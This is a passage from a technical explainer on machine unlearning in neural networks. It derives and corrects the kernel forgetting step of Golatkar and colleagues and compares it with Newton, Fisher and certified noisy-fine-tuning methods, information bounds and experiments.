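The proof in the supplement correctly defines the step as w(retain) − w(all), but both end points contain the reversed residual f0 − Y noted earlier. The algebra from there is sound until the last line. In the two-weight example, the line before it gives (0, 2), which has the right length but the wrong direction. The last line changes the retain residual from f0 − Y to Y − f0, which happens to correct the retain term, but it doesn't change the forget residual, so the forget term is still reversed. The supplement that Golatkar and colleagues published with the conference version has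 the same signs.

Later papers copied the formula and introduced further errors. *Fast-NTK* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) applies the kernel method to a small share of a network's weights. Its version of the formula keeps both plus signs and puts Θ_ff⁻¹ in the bracket where Θ_rr⁻¹ belongs. The matrices then have compatible sizes only if the forget and retain sets are equally large, but in the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments the forget set was one class out of ten. *Fast-NTK* also defines the residuals using the trained model's outputs instead of the starting model's. If the trained model fits its labels exactly, these residuals are zero, so the step would be zero too. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), which compares the kernel method with ten other unlearning methods, prints the same version.

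The next table shows each version applied to the two-weight example, whose forget and retain sets are the same size. The target is an output of 1 on both examples.

| Version | Bracket | Step | Output on retain example | Output on forget example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 2 | (0, −2) | 1 | 1 |
| Line before the last in the proof | 2 | (0, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Proposition 2 as printed | 4 | (0, 4) | 1 | 7 |
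| Li and colleagues, with starting outputs | 3.5 | (0, 3.5) | 1 | 6.5 |
| Li and colleagues, with trained outputs | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 3 |

Every version uses the right P and so leaves the retain output at 1, which means accuracy on retained data can't reveal the mistake. An implementer can catch it by comparing the formula's result with w(retain) − w(all), computed directly on a small example with a nonzero e_f.

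The published experiments probably did not use the wrong sign. According to the supplement, Golatkar and colleagues computed the step by rescaling the difference between the two linearized end points, instead of using the formula in Proposition 2. This would still give a reversed step if they computed the end points with f0 − Y. But they also moved a trained network gradually along the step and measured its distance from the retrained model's outputs. On the forget set, a reversed step should have increased this distance, but it fell along the way and was smallest at the end of the step.

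The later papers' results don't depend on the printed equation either. *The Unseen Threat* used the original public code, the main part of which is in the notebook Forgetting.ipynb in Golatkar's repository *SelectiveForgetting*. Li and colleagues cannot have run their equation as written, because its matrix product is undefined for their data.

### The step with weight decay

Weight decay toward w0 adds λI to the kernel. The added term lies on the diagonal, so it changes Θ_rr and Θ_ff but neither of the mixed blocks. The derivation goes through as before and gives

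w(retain) = w(all) − P_λ J_fᵀ M_λ (e_f − Θ_fr (Θ_rr + λI)⁻¹ e_r),

with

P_λ = I − J_rᵀ (Θ_rr + λI)⁻¹ J_r,

M_λ = [Θ_ff + λI − Θ_fr (Θ_rr + λI)⁻¹ Θ_rf]⁻¹.

This is still the exact difference between the two solutions, now for a linearized network trained with weight decay. But P_λ is no longer an exact projection. Along a direction in weight space corresponding to an eigenvalue θ of Θ_rr, P removes the whole component, while P_λ keeps a fraction λ/(θ + λ) of it. Applying P_λ again shrinks the remaining part further, whereas applying a projection a second time changes nothing.

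The step can therefore change the retained outputs, as it should. With λ = 1, the two-weight model trained on both examples ends at (1, 1), and the model trained on the retain example alone ends at (0.5, 0), so the step is (−0.5, −1). The output on the retain example falls from 1 to 0.5, further from its label, because the forget example had helped raise the first weight against the penalty. In their mixed-privacy paper, Golatkar and colleagues give a general rule for the exact forgetting step under any quadratic loss, based on the gradient and curvature of the retained loss. Their rule gives the same step here.

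The ridge matters most when a forget example closely resembles a retained one but has a different label. If the forget gradient changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1) and the labels stay at 1 and 3, the perpendicular part is only (0, 0.1), so M is 100. Fitting both labels requires weights of (1, 20), and the step is (0, −20). The linear approximation is unlikely to hold over a step that large. A ridge of only 0.1 reduces the step to (−0.95, −1.04), because the original model no longer fits the conflicting labels and instead outputs about 1.86 and 1.96. Li and colleagues mention numerical instability as a known concern with kernel unlearning, and nearly dependent gradients are one possible source of it.

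The formula assumes that both trainings use the same ridge, but the ridge changes if the loss is an average over the examples, as in the mixed-privacy paper. Forgetting 25 of 500 images then lowers it by 5%. In the two-weight model, a ridge of 1 for both examples would become 0.5 for the retain example alone, so the retrained weights would be (0.67, 0) instead of (0.5, 0). The block formula omits this change, but it can be included by computing the two end points separately, each with its own ridge.

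### The procedure and the data it needs

The inputs are the starting weights w0, the weights of the original model, the retain and forget sets with their labels, and the weight decay coefficient λ. The calculation below is for a loss that sums over examples.

1. Run the starting network on both sets and subtract its outputs from the labels, which gives e_r and e_f.
2. Compute the Jacobians J_r and J_f at w0.
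3. Multiply them to get Θ_rr, Θ_rf and Θ_ff. Θ_fr is the transpose of Θ_rf.
4. Solve (Θ_rr + λI) c = e_r for the vector c, and (Θ_rr + λI) B = Θ_rf for the matrix B.
5. Compute the bracket, e_f − Θ_fr c.
6. Solve (Θ_ff + λI − Θ_fr B) α_f = e_f − Θ_fr c for the forget coefficients α_f.
7. Compute the forgetting step, J_rᵀ B α_f − J_fᵀ α_f.
8. Add the step to the weights of the original model.

The expression in line 7 equals −P_λ J_fᵀ α_f, but it avoids forming P_λ, which has one row and one column for every weight. For a network with a few million weights, P_λ would have trillions of entries. Even without P_λ, the Jacobians and Θ_rr limit the method to small data sets. Golatkar and colleagues also add random noise to the weights after the step, to mask errors in the linear approximation.

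They found that taking the Jacobian at the trained weights instead of w0 gave a better estimate of the direction, although the two would be identical if the network were linear. The new linear model's output at w0 is the trained network's output minus J(w(all) − w0), so e_r and e_f in the first line of the procedure should be the labels minus that value. Using the trained network's residuals instead would repeat the mistake in the last row of the table of formulas, where the step vanishes.

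The procedure needs the whole retain set, because J_r and the retained labels determine the bracket, and J_r determines which weight changes are safe. Golatkar and colleagues mention that the retained data may no longer be available, which would make retraining impossible. Their method can't be used then either, unless the operator saved the retain Jacobian and the starting residuals beforehand. Unlike retraining, it avoids repeated passes of gradient descent through the retain set.

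## How the kernel step differs from Newton and Fisher forgetting

Before the kernel method, researchers computed forgetting steps from the slope and curvature of the loss. Write L_r for the loss on the retain set, g_r for its gradient at the original weights w, and H_r for its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at the same point. Newton's method approximates L_r by the quadratic function with that gradient and Hessian, then jumps to the quadratic's minimum:

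w − H_r⁻¹ g_r.

If L_r is quadratic and has only one minimum, a single Newton step reaches that minimum from any starting point. The one-weight model fitted earlier by least squares is an example. Its retained examples were (1, 1) and (2, 4). At the trained weight of 2.5, the gradient of the retained loss is (2.5 − 1) + 2(5 − 4) = 3.5, and the second derivative is 1 + 4 = 5. The Newton step is therefore −3.5/5 = −0.7, which moves the weight to 1.8, the same value that retraining gives.

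Computing this step doesn't always require the retain set. At the minimum of the full loss, the gradients of the retain and forget sets cancel, so g_r is minus the gradient on the forget set. Golatkar and colleagues point out that an operator who stored the full Hessian after training could subtract the forget set's share and compute the whole step from the forget set. But for a network with millions of weights, that Hessian would have trillions of entries.

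### Certified removal for convex models

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, used the Newton step to prove (ε, δ) guarantees for linear models. Their models minimize a convex loss plus weight decay, so there is one minimum and the Hessian is always invertible. For least squares the step is exact, which gives ε = 0 without noise. For logistic regression the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step ends slightly away from the minimum. They measure this error by the gradient of the retained loss at the end point. With n examples of norm at most 1 and a weight decay coefficient λ per example, they prove that removing one example leaves a gradient of norm at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)).

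Even a tiny error in the updated weights can reveal a deletion. If only one training example uses a feature, retraining without that example leaves the feature's weight at exactly zero, so any other value shows that the example was in the data. Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random linear term to the loss before training, which shifts the minimum by an unpredictable amount. Each deletion adds to a running bound on the total error, and the operator retrains when the bound exceeds a budget set by ε, δ and the amount of noise.

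They tested this on a linear classifier that used features from a network pretrained on public data. It was trained to recognise scenes in a million photographs from the LSUN collection. Removing data took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. In another test, on handwritten 3s and 8s, the digits that needed the largest steps were oddly shaped, and those that needed the smallest were typical.

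The Newton step changes only the linear layer, so it can't remove private data from the network that computes the features. Guo and colleagues therefore used differential privacy when training the feature network on private data. On photographs of house numbers, with ε of about 0.1, combining this network with Newton removal for the linear layer gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. They left removal from models with non-convex losses as an open problem.

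Later work has extended the method but has not removed all of its limits. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) still identifies the convexity assumption and the computation required for the Hessian as the main obstacles for deep networks. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) studies a single Newton step with added noise when the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026), a modified Newton method converges quickly even if the original and retrained weights are far apart.

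### From a Newton step to noise alone

In their 2019 paper, Golatkar and colleagues wanted a method for deep networks. Their theory also assumes quadratic losses, but it allows for training that stops early. Suppose gradient flow has run for time t on the full loss, whose Hessian is H. Let d be the displacement from the minimum of the full loss to the current weights w, and d_r the displacement from the minimum of the retained loss to w. Running the training backwards recovers w0, and running it forwards again on the retained loss gives

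w + e^(−H_r t) e^(Ht) d − e^(−H_r t)(d − d_r) − d_r.

Proposition 3 of the paper has a plus sign before the third term, where the proof in the appendix correctly has a minus sign. With the plus sign, the formula gives w + 2(d − d_r) at t = 0, when no training has happened and the weights should still be w. As t grows, both exponential terms vanish, because e^(Ht) d always equals w0 minus the minimum of the full loss. This leaves w − d_r, the Newton step.

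Golatkar and colleagues tested the formula on a small logistic regression problem, using 100 random seeds and stopping training after ten epochs. The distribution of scrubbed weights overlapped almost perfectly with that of the retrained weights. The terms that depend on t were essential because training had not converged. These terms can be unstable, since e^(Ht) grows exponentially and real training only roughly follows gradient flow. The researchers therefore capped the growth.

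The Hessian of a deep network is impractical to compute and may have negative eigenvalues, in which case a Newton step can increase the loss. Golatkar and colleagues therefore replaced it with the Fisher matrix F, the average outer product of the gradients of the log-likelihood, which never has negative eigenvalues. But F is as large as the Hessian, so they kept only its diagonal, one number per weight. They found this approximation too crude for a full Newton step.

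A diagonal approximation of the Hessian can make the step far too large. Suppose 100 weights are each 1 too high, the second derivative for each weight is 1, and the mixed second derivative for every pair is 0.9. The gradient for each weight is then 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1. Dividing by the diagonal entry of 1 lowers every weight by 90.1, whereas the full Hessian would lower each by the correct amount, 1. The diagonal step is too large because it is computed for each weight as if the others would stay fixed.

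Fisher forgetting, as applied to deep networks, omits the Newton step and only adds random noise to each weight. Weights with small Fisher values get more noise, because changing them should do little damage to predictions on the retain set. In theory, the noise should have a standard deviation proportional to F^(−1/4), where F is the weight's Fisher value, but F^(−1/2) worked better in the experiments. A coefficient sets the overall amount of noise, and raising it removes more information but lowers accuracy. Since the noise doesn't move the weights towards those of a model retrained without the forget set, the two sets of weights must already be close. Pretraining helps keep them close, because training with and without the forget set then starts from the same point and takes less time.

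Golatkar and colleagues also tried a variational version, which optimizes the noise to be as large as possible while keeping the average loss on the retain set low. It measures the loss at many points around the weights, so it depends less on gradients at a single point, which can be misleading if the loss is irregular.

### How much the noise damaged the network

Both versions were tested on All-CNN, a small convolutional network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The forget set was either 100 images from one class or the whole class. The table gives errors averaged over three seeds.

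| Forget set | Model | Forget error | Retain error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images | Retrained | 19.3% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 100 images | Fisher | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| 100 images | Variational | 6.3% | 8.8% | 20.9% |
| Whole class | Retrained | 100% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Whole class | Fisher | 100% | 2.6% | 23.7% |
| Whole class | Variational | 100% | 2.3% | 22.8% |

With 100 images to forget, the forget error after Fisher forgetting was within a standard deviation of the retrained model's. But the noise also made the network misclassify 8% of the retained images, so some of the apparent forgetting was probably general damage. Fisher forgetting did not match retraining in other settings. On a ResNet-18, a deeper network, the forget error was 16.0% after Fisher forgetting and 25.2% after retraining. With All-CNN and a data set of celebrity faces, the figures were 8.0% and 15.3%.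 The variational version did about as much damage as Fisher forgetting, and its forget error on CIFAR-10 was further from the retrained model's.

Forgetting a whole class worked better: both versions reached the target of 100% error on the forget set with less damage to performance on the remaining data. Hiding the class came closer to the retrained model's errors, but relearn times gave some evidence that the noise removed more information than simpler methods did. Networks fine-tuned with random labels or reversed gradients relearned the forgotten data quickly, while the noisy networks took longer, closer to the retrained model's time.

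In the kernel paper, Golatkar and colleagues attribute the damage from Fisher forgetting to the distance between the original and retrained weights, which the method has to cover with noise alone. The kernel step moves the weights first, so it needs less noise, and it came closer to retraining in their comparison. *The Unseen Threat* found the same ordering on a small image data set.

### Why the Hessian cannot locate the retrained weights

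A more accurate Hessian would not be enough to fix the Newton step in a network with more weights than rows in J_r. For a linearized network with squared loss and no weight decay,

H_r = J_rᵀ J_r.

This matrix has one row and one column per weight, but its rank is at most the number of rows in J_r. The main kernel experiments have 2,375 rows and millions of weights, so almost all the matrix's eigenvalues would be zero. For squared loss, the full Fisher matrix has the same problem because the two matrices are identical.

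The two-weight example makes the problem visible. The retain example has gradient (1, 0) and label 1, and training on both examples from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2). The Hessian of the retained loss is

| H_r | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 1 | 0 |
| Second weight | 0 | 0 |

The Hessian of the retained loss has no inverse at the original weights, (1, 2), because the loss is zero whenever the first weight is 1, whatever the second weight is. These weights already minimize the loss, so its gradient is also zero. A Newton step that uses the pseudoinverse, a common substitute for the inverse, therefore leaves the weights unchanged.

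The kernel formula gives J_rᵀ Θ_rr⁻¹ e_r = (1, 0), which is where retraining ends, because it includes the starting weights and allows movement only along the retained gradients. H_r and g_r are computed at the original weights and contain neither the starting weights nor this restriction. The two points also give different outputs on the forget example.

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves a general version of this failure. If a network fits every training label exactly and the loss is lowest at an exact fit, the loss gradient is zero on both the retain and forget sets. Multiplying it by any matrix still gives zero, so an update built from those gradients can at most add noise.

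Block and colleagues respond by defining the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set, such as the one with the smallest weights. They start from the original weights and look for the change that makes the model as simple as possible while staying perpendicular to every retained gradient. For a linear model, the smallest weights reachable this way are w − Pw, where P is the projection from the kernel formula. This is the shorter version of the kernel step with w0 = 0. For other values of w0, the kernel method instead selects the fit nearest w0. Block and colleagues also penalize large changes, because a nonlinear network's gradients describe it accurately only near the weights where they were computed.

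The kernel step is not always a better choice than the Newton step. If J_r has more rows than columns and its columns are linearly independent, H_r is invertible but Θ_rr is not. The retained loss then has a single minimum, which the Newton step finds. The linear models of Guo and colleagues usually meet these conditions, although their weight decay makes the Hessian invertible in any case.

### Newton steps on trained networks

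Classifiers trained with cross-entropy do not reach a gradient of exactly zero, because the loss can always fall further. The Newton step divides these small gradients by curvatures close to zero, so the result can be enormous. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined the Hessian of a convolutional network with 20,728 weights, trained on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes in ten categories). Many of the Hessian's eigenvalues were zero, and its rank fell during training.

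They then removed a random 80% of the training set, enough to produce a visible change. A Newton step with the pseudoinverse had an average length of 3,709. Damping, which in this case added 0.001 to the diagonal of the Hessian, reduced the average to 839. Both steps lowered test accuracy to about 9%, roughly the level of guessing, while the retrained model reached 84.9%.

Bui and colleagues avoided this by adding a penalty proportional to the cube of the step's length. This in effect sets the damping constant, with more damping for longer steps. The average step shrank to 0.36, and test accuracy was 85.2%. The computation took 6,355 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining this small network. A version that uses random batches took 36 seconds. A later version of the study, *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, reports that large language models have the same problem with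 near-zero curvature.

The kernel step did not damage the network in this test, but it caused almost no forgetting. Accuracy on the removed images was 88.8% after the step, almost the same as for the original model, whereas retraining lowered it to 85.4%. A step can therefore have a definite end point for the linearized network and still not be useful on the real one.

### With a ridge, the two steps are the same

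Weight decay toward w0 removes the null-space problem for the Newton step as well. Let d now stand for w − w0. The retained loss of the linearized network becomes ½‖J_r d − e_r‖² + (λ/2)‖d‖². Its Hessian is J_rᵀ J_r + λI, which is invertible, and its gradient is (J_rᵀ J_r + λI)d − J_rᵀ e_r. Subtracting the inverse Hessian times the gradient from d cancels the first term, so the Newton step ends at

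w0 + (J_rᵀ J_r + λI)⁻¹ J_rᵀ e_r.

The kernel formula for the retrained weights is

w0 + J_rᵀ (J_r J_rᵀ + λI)⁻¹ e_r.

To compare them, multiply out J_rᵀ(J_r J_rᵀ + λI) and (J_rᵀ J_r + λI)J_rᵀ. Both equal J_rᵀ J_r J_rᵀ + λJ_rᵀ. Multiplying this equality by the inverse of J_rᵀ J_r + λI on the left and the inverse of J_r J_rᵀ + λI on the right gives

J_rᵀ (J_r J_rᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (J_rᵀ J_r + λI)⁻¹ J_rᵀ.

This is called the push-through identity because J_rᵀ moves from one side of the inverse to the other. It implies that the two end points are identical for every λ above zero. As λ approaches zero, both approach the kernel's end point without weight decay, although the Newton formula is undefined at λ = 0.

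The penalty must enter the gradient as well as the Hessian. Damping changes only the Hessian, so in the two-weight example the gradient stays zero and so does the step. Weight decay toward w0 with λ = 0.01 adds 0.01 × (1, 2) to the gradient at (1, 2), making it (0.01, 0.02). The Hessian's diagonal becomes (1.01, 0.01), and the Newton step ends at (0.99, 0), as the kernel formula does.

The Newton step is more sensitive to errors than the kernel formula in this example. It finds the correct change of −2 in the second weight by dividing 0.02 by 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in that part of the gradient would shift the result by 0.1. The kernel formula divides the starting residual by 1.01, so an error of 0.001 in the residual would shift the result by about 0.001. The kernel matrix is also much smaller than the Hessian when there are few examples. With 2,375 rows, it has 5.6 million entries, while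 the Hessian has trillions.

On a nonlinear network, the two end points generally differ even with a ridge. The true Hessian contains the second derivatives of the network's outputs, which the linearization leaves out. The Newton step also uses gradients at the original weights, while the kernel formula uses gradients at w0, and these differ once training has moved the weights.

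## Adding noise, and bounding what an attacker can still learn

On a real network, neither the kernel step nor the Newton step ends exactly at the retrained weights. In the three-weight example, the kernel step left a gap of 0.021. Golatkar and colleagues assume an attacker who has the scrubbed weights and knows the retain set and the training algorithm. If training is deterministic, this attacker can retrain on the retain set and subtract the result from the scrubbed weights. From any difference, however small, the attacker can tell that the model was once trained on something else. The difference can also help identify the missing data, because different forget sets usually leave different errors. Guo and colleagues note that in linear models, the direction of the leftover gradient may leak information about the removed example.

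Scrubbing therefore ends by adding enough random noise to the weights to make the gap hard to detect. The comparison is with the retrained model after adding the same kind of noise to it. An attacker may still notice the noise and infer that someone requested a deletion, but should learn little about the deleted data.

### Noise that follows the Fisher matrix

After the kernel step, Golatkar and colleagues add Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance σ²F⁻¹, where F is the Fisher matrix of the retain set at the scrubbed weights and σ² sets the overall amount of noise. As in Fisher forgetting, the weights that matter least to predictions on the retain set get the most noise.

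Near a minimum of the retained loss, where the Hessian is H, adding noise with covariance Σ raises the loss by ½ tr(HΣ) on average. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1. Noise with variance 0.01 in both adds 0.5 to the loss through the first weight and 0.005 through the second. Variances of 0.001 and 0.1 spread the noise over the same area but add only 0.05 through each weight, for a total of 0.1, about a fifth as much. For a given rise in loss, a covariance proportional to H⁻¹ spreads the noise over the largest area. F is used in place of H.

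In their 2019 paper, Golatkar and colleagues use a different criterion, which gives a different noise covariance Σ. They minimize the retained loss plus a multiple of the information left in the weights. The best Σ then satisfies ΣHΣ ∝ Σ_h, where Σ_h is the covariance of the errors left by the step. If these errors are equally large in every direction, Σ should be proportional to H^(−1/2). The choice H⁻¹ is optimal if the errors are largest where the loss is flattest. That is plausible, but the paper's stated reason for its choice is that it worked better in practice.

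F⁻¹ does not exist if F has zero eigenvalues, as it does when a linearized network has more weights than retained rows. Taken literally, the formula would add unlimited noise in the null space of the retain set, which would leave the linearized outputs on retained images unchanged but ruin those on new images. The 2019 paper keeps only the diagonal of F, which mostly avoids the problem, since a diagonal entry is zero only if changing that weight alone doesn't affect the retained predictions.

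### From the weights to the attacker's knowledge

Two quantities from information theory measure what the noise fails to hide. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = the average of log(p/q) over samples from p.

The KL divergence is zero if the distributions p and q are identical, and grows as samples from p become easier to tell apart from samples from q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much one variable reveals about the other. It is the average KL divergence between the distribution of b given a and the distribution of b when a is unknown. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 0.69 nats of information.

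Let s be some fact about the forget set that the attacker wants, such as whether it contains a certain person's photograph. The retain set is fixed, and the forget set is treated as a random draw. Training turns the data into weights, scrubbing uses the forget set to change those weights, and the scrubbed network turns queries into outputs. The outputs depend on s only through the forget set, and on the forget set only through the scrubbed weights. Since processing cannot create information about its source, Golatkar and colleagues get

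I(s; outputs) ≤ I(D_f; outputs) ≤ I(D_f; scrubbed weights).

The middle term bounds what a black-box attacker can learn from queries and outputs alone, and the last term bounds what a white-box attacker can learn with access to the weights.

Neither term is easy to compute, because each involves a distribution averaged over all possible forget sets. The paper replaces that distribution with a reference that does not depend on the forget set, the retrained model plus noise. This can only increase the average KL divergence, so the result is still an upper bound. A second inequality makes it possible to compare original and retrained models in pairs that share a random seed.

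### The two Gaussian bounds

For a fixed seed, the scrubbed and reference weights are two Gaussians. Let Δw be the gap between their means, Σ and Σ₀ their covariances, and k the number of weights. The standard formula for their KL divergence is

½ [Δwᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ Δw + tr(Σ Σ₀⁻¹) − log det(Σ Σ₀⁻¹) − k].

The white-box bound is the average of this quantity over seeds and forget sets. If the two covariances are equal, the last three terms cancel and only ½ Δwᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δw remains. With Fisher-shaped noise, this becomes Δwᵀ F Δw / (2σ²), so errors count most in the directions that affect predictions on the retained data, where the noise is smallest.

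The black-box bound applies the same formula to outputs. Let J_x be the Jacobian for the attacker's queries and Δf the gap between the two models' average outputs on them. If the outputs are close to linear in the weights over the range of the noise, they are also Gaussian, with covariance J_x Σ J_xᵀ. With equal covariances, the bound is

½ Δfᵀ (J_x Σ J_xᵀ)⁻¹ Δf.

The main text of the kernel paper prints both bounds with a plus sign before the log-determinant, but the sign should be minus, as in the supplement's proof. The error matters only when the covariances differ. For one weight with no gap and half the reference variance, the correct divergence is 0.10 nats, while the printed expression gives −1.19, which cannot be an upper bound on information. Both versions also omit the factor ½. With the correct sign, the bound is still valid without that factor, but twice as large as it needs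 to be.

### More noise, less information, more error

The one-weight model fitted by least squares shows the trade-off. Its original weight was 2.5 and its retrained weight 1.8, a gap of 0.7. If an imperfect step moves the weight to 1.9, the gap falls to 0.1. With noise of standard deviation s, the bound is the squared gap divided by 2s². The retained loss has a second derivative of 5, so the noise raises that loss by 2.5s² on average.

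The table also gives the success rate of the best possible guess about whether a noisy weight came from the original model or the retrained one, if both are equally likely beforehand. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) measures unlearning by the same kind of test, in which an observer must tell apart two Gaussians with different means.

| Noise s | Bound without step (nats) | Best guess without step | Bound after step (nats) | Best guess after step | Added loss |
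|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.5 | over 99% | 0.5 | 69% | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 96% | 0.125 | 60% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 76% | 0.02 | 54% | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.245 | 64% | 0.005 | 52% | 2.5 |

The retrained model's loss is 0.4, so the noise in the last two rows more than doubles the loss. Without the step, noise that brings the bound down to 0.1 nats would add 6.1 to the loss. After the step, it adds only 0.125. The step makes the gap seven times smaller, and the required variance is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls by a factor of 49.

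Golatkar and colleagues found the same trade-off in deep networks. As they increased σ², both bounds fell and test error rose. At the same accuracy, the bound for a single query was far below the white-box bound.

The white-box bound can be too large to be useful. The 2019 paper, which added noise to deep networks without taking a step, reports bounds of about 33,000 nats for 100 forgotten CIFAR-10 images and 458,000 for a whole class. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 0.69 nats, so these bounds don't rule out any membership attack. They are only upper limits, so they don't show that an attack would succeed either. In the same paper's small logistic regression problem, the remaining information was below 1 nat.

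### Why the choice of query matters

A single query reveals the weight gap only along the gradient of that query's output. For example, if two weights have Fisher values of 1 and 0.01, and σ = 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on the first weight and 0.1 on the second. If the step leaves a gap of (0.01, 0.3), the white-box bound is 5 nats. The next table gives the black-box bound for three possible queries.

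| Gradient of the query | Output gap | Noise in the output | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), like a retained example | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1), like a forgotten example | 0.31 | 0.10 | 4.76 |
| (0, 0.01), chosen by an attacker | 0.003 | 0.001 | 4.50 |

The first query misses most of the gap, which lies along the second weight. Deep networks have millions of weights, so a few ordinary queries usually miss most of the gap between the scrubbed and retrained weights. Golatkar and colleagues often found that the two sets of weights were far apart in directions that barely changed the outputs.

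The forgotten example reveals much more because its gradient points partly along the gap. In the paper's experiments, too, queries with forgotten images gave higher bounds than queries with retained or test images. The attacker's query has the smallest output gap of the three, but its small gradient also shrinks the noise. If the attacker can read the output precisely enough, this query reveals almost as much as the forgotten example, so similar outputs don't rule out a leak.

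An attacker learns nothing more by repeating a query, because the noise is added to the weights once and the same input always gives the same output. Different queries can reveal more, and the first two in the table together determine both weights, which raises the bound to the full 5 nats. Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether unlimited queries could always recover the weights of a deep network. If they could, black-box access would be as revealing as white-box access.

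### What the bounds cannot certify

Computing either gap, Δw or Δf, requires the retrained model, so the bounds, like the readout functions, are useful for comparing methods in research but not for certifying a particular deletion. Only the black-box formula relies on local linearity, an assumption that becomes less reliable as the noise grows. The white-box formula is exact for Gaussian noise of any size.

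The bounds are also averages over forget sets and seeds. One unusual photograph could leak far more than the average, and experimenters estimate the average from very few runs, with a single seed for each calculation in the 2019 figures. The bounds don't cover anything learned in pretraining, so the forget set must not overlap with the pretraining data.

The (ε, δ) guarantee defined earlier is stricter because it has to hold for every forget set. Noise shaped like the inverse curvature can meet this standard if someone can prove a limit on the gap. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* does so for linear models such as logistic regression, with noise of covariance σ²B⁻¹, where B is the sum of outer products of the retained inputs. If the gap, measured in the norm defined by B, is at most r, it is enough to set

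σ = (r/ε) · max{1, 2√(2 ln(2/δ))}.

For ε just below 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.9 times r. In the one-weight example, a gap of 0.1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.99, close to the last row of the first table. Less noise might also meet the definition, since the formula is sufficient but not necessary. In a model with d weights, the typical length of the noise vector in that norm is σ√d, so the damage can grow quickly with the size of the model. Repeated deletions further complicate the guarantee, which Kuang and Xia extend to the whole sequence of released models.

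### Certified unlearning by noisy fine-tuning

Nobody can easily prove a limit on the gap for a deep network. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, impose one instead. They shrink the original weights, if necessary, to a maximum length C₀. They then train on the retain set for T steps with learning rate γ, limiting each gradient to length C₁ and adding fresh noise after each step. The reference is the same procedure applied to a retrained model. The two runs start at most 2C₀ apart, and each step can add at most 2γC₁ to that distance. Without weight decay, (ε, δ)-unlearning holds if the noise variance at each step is

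σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T).

The formula doesn't require the retrained weights or any assumption about the shape of the loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes noisy fine-tuning as the typical way to get such guarantees for non-convex models. But the guarantee doesn't ensure accuracy, because a procedure that always returned the same useless weights would also satisfy it.

The noise in these experiments was large. In one CIFAR-10 run, a network with about 20,000 weights received noise with standard deviation 0.25 per weight at each of 30 steps. The noise vector at each step had a length of about 35, while the starting weight vector was limited to a length of 20. Accuracy collapsed, but ordinary fine-tuning restored it faster than training from scratch did. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the network reached 40% accuracy after 10 epochs and 50% after 23, while retraining took 18 and 30 epochs.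 The advantage was smaller for a classifier on top of a pretrained ResNet-18, which took 32 epochs to reach 60% on CIFAR-100, compared with 34 for retraining.

Larger networks may not recover their accuracy. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and stayed low through 300 steps of further fine-tuning.

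They argue that the guarantee itself causes part of the problem. It covers any two starting points within the length limit, including random weights. If a fixed number of noisy steps produced an accurate model from the trained weights, the same steps would have to produce a similarly accurate one from random weights. That would be a faster way to train from scratch, so the method can't guarantee good accuracy while also being faster than the fastest possible retraining.

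Dolgova and Stich therefore replace C₀ with half an estimated limit on the distance between the original and retrained weights. They also add noise to only one block of weights at a time. When they removed a CIFAR-10 class, test accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 86.1% for retraining, and unlearning took 0.85 minutes, compared with 46 for retraining. But the certificate holds only if the estimate is right, and the estimate came from ten pairs of training runs with and without some of the data. The operator can do those runs in advance, but must repeat them if the kind of deletion changes substantially.

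Applying a kernel step before adding noise could shorten that distance and reduce the noise required. To certify the result, the operator would need a reliable upper bound on the remaining distance. Golatkar and colleagues do not provide one for nonlinear networks.

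## How closely the method has matched retraining in experiments

Nobody has proved how close the kernel step comes to the retrained weights of a real network, so the evidence comes from experiments. Golatkar and colleagues ran the first ones on very small data sets. They took 100 training images from each of the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and of Lacuna-10, a collection of photographs of ten celebrities. Each data set therefore had 500 training images, with another 500 for testing. The forget set was 25 training images from the first class, which is airplanes in CIFAR-10. The other 75 stayed in the retain set.

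### The 2020 experiments

Golatkar and colleagues pretrained All-CNN for 30 epochs on a related data set. They used CIFAR-100 for the experiments on ordinary photographs and Lacuna-100, which shows other celebrities, for those on faces. They then fine-tuned all the weights until the network classified every training image correctly. For the retrained model, they started from the same pretrained weights but used only the 475 retained images. They ran each experiment three times.

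The experiments compared the kernel method with Fisher forgetting and with a baseline that continues to train the original model on the retain set. The target for each readout function was a value within one standard deviation of the retrained model's average. The results appear as plots without printed values.

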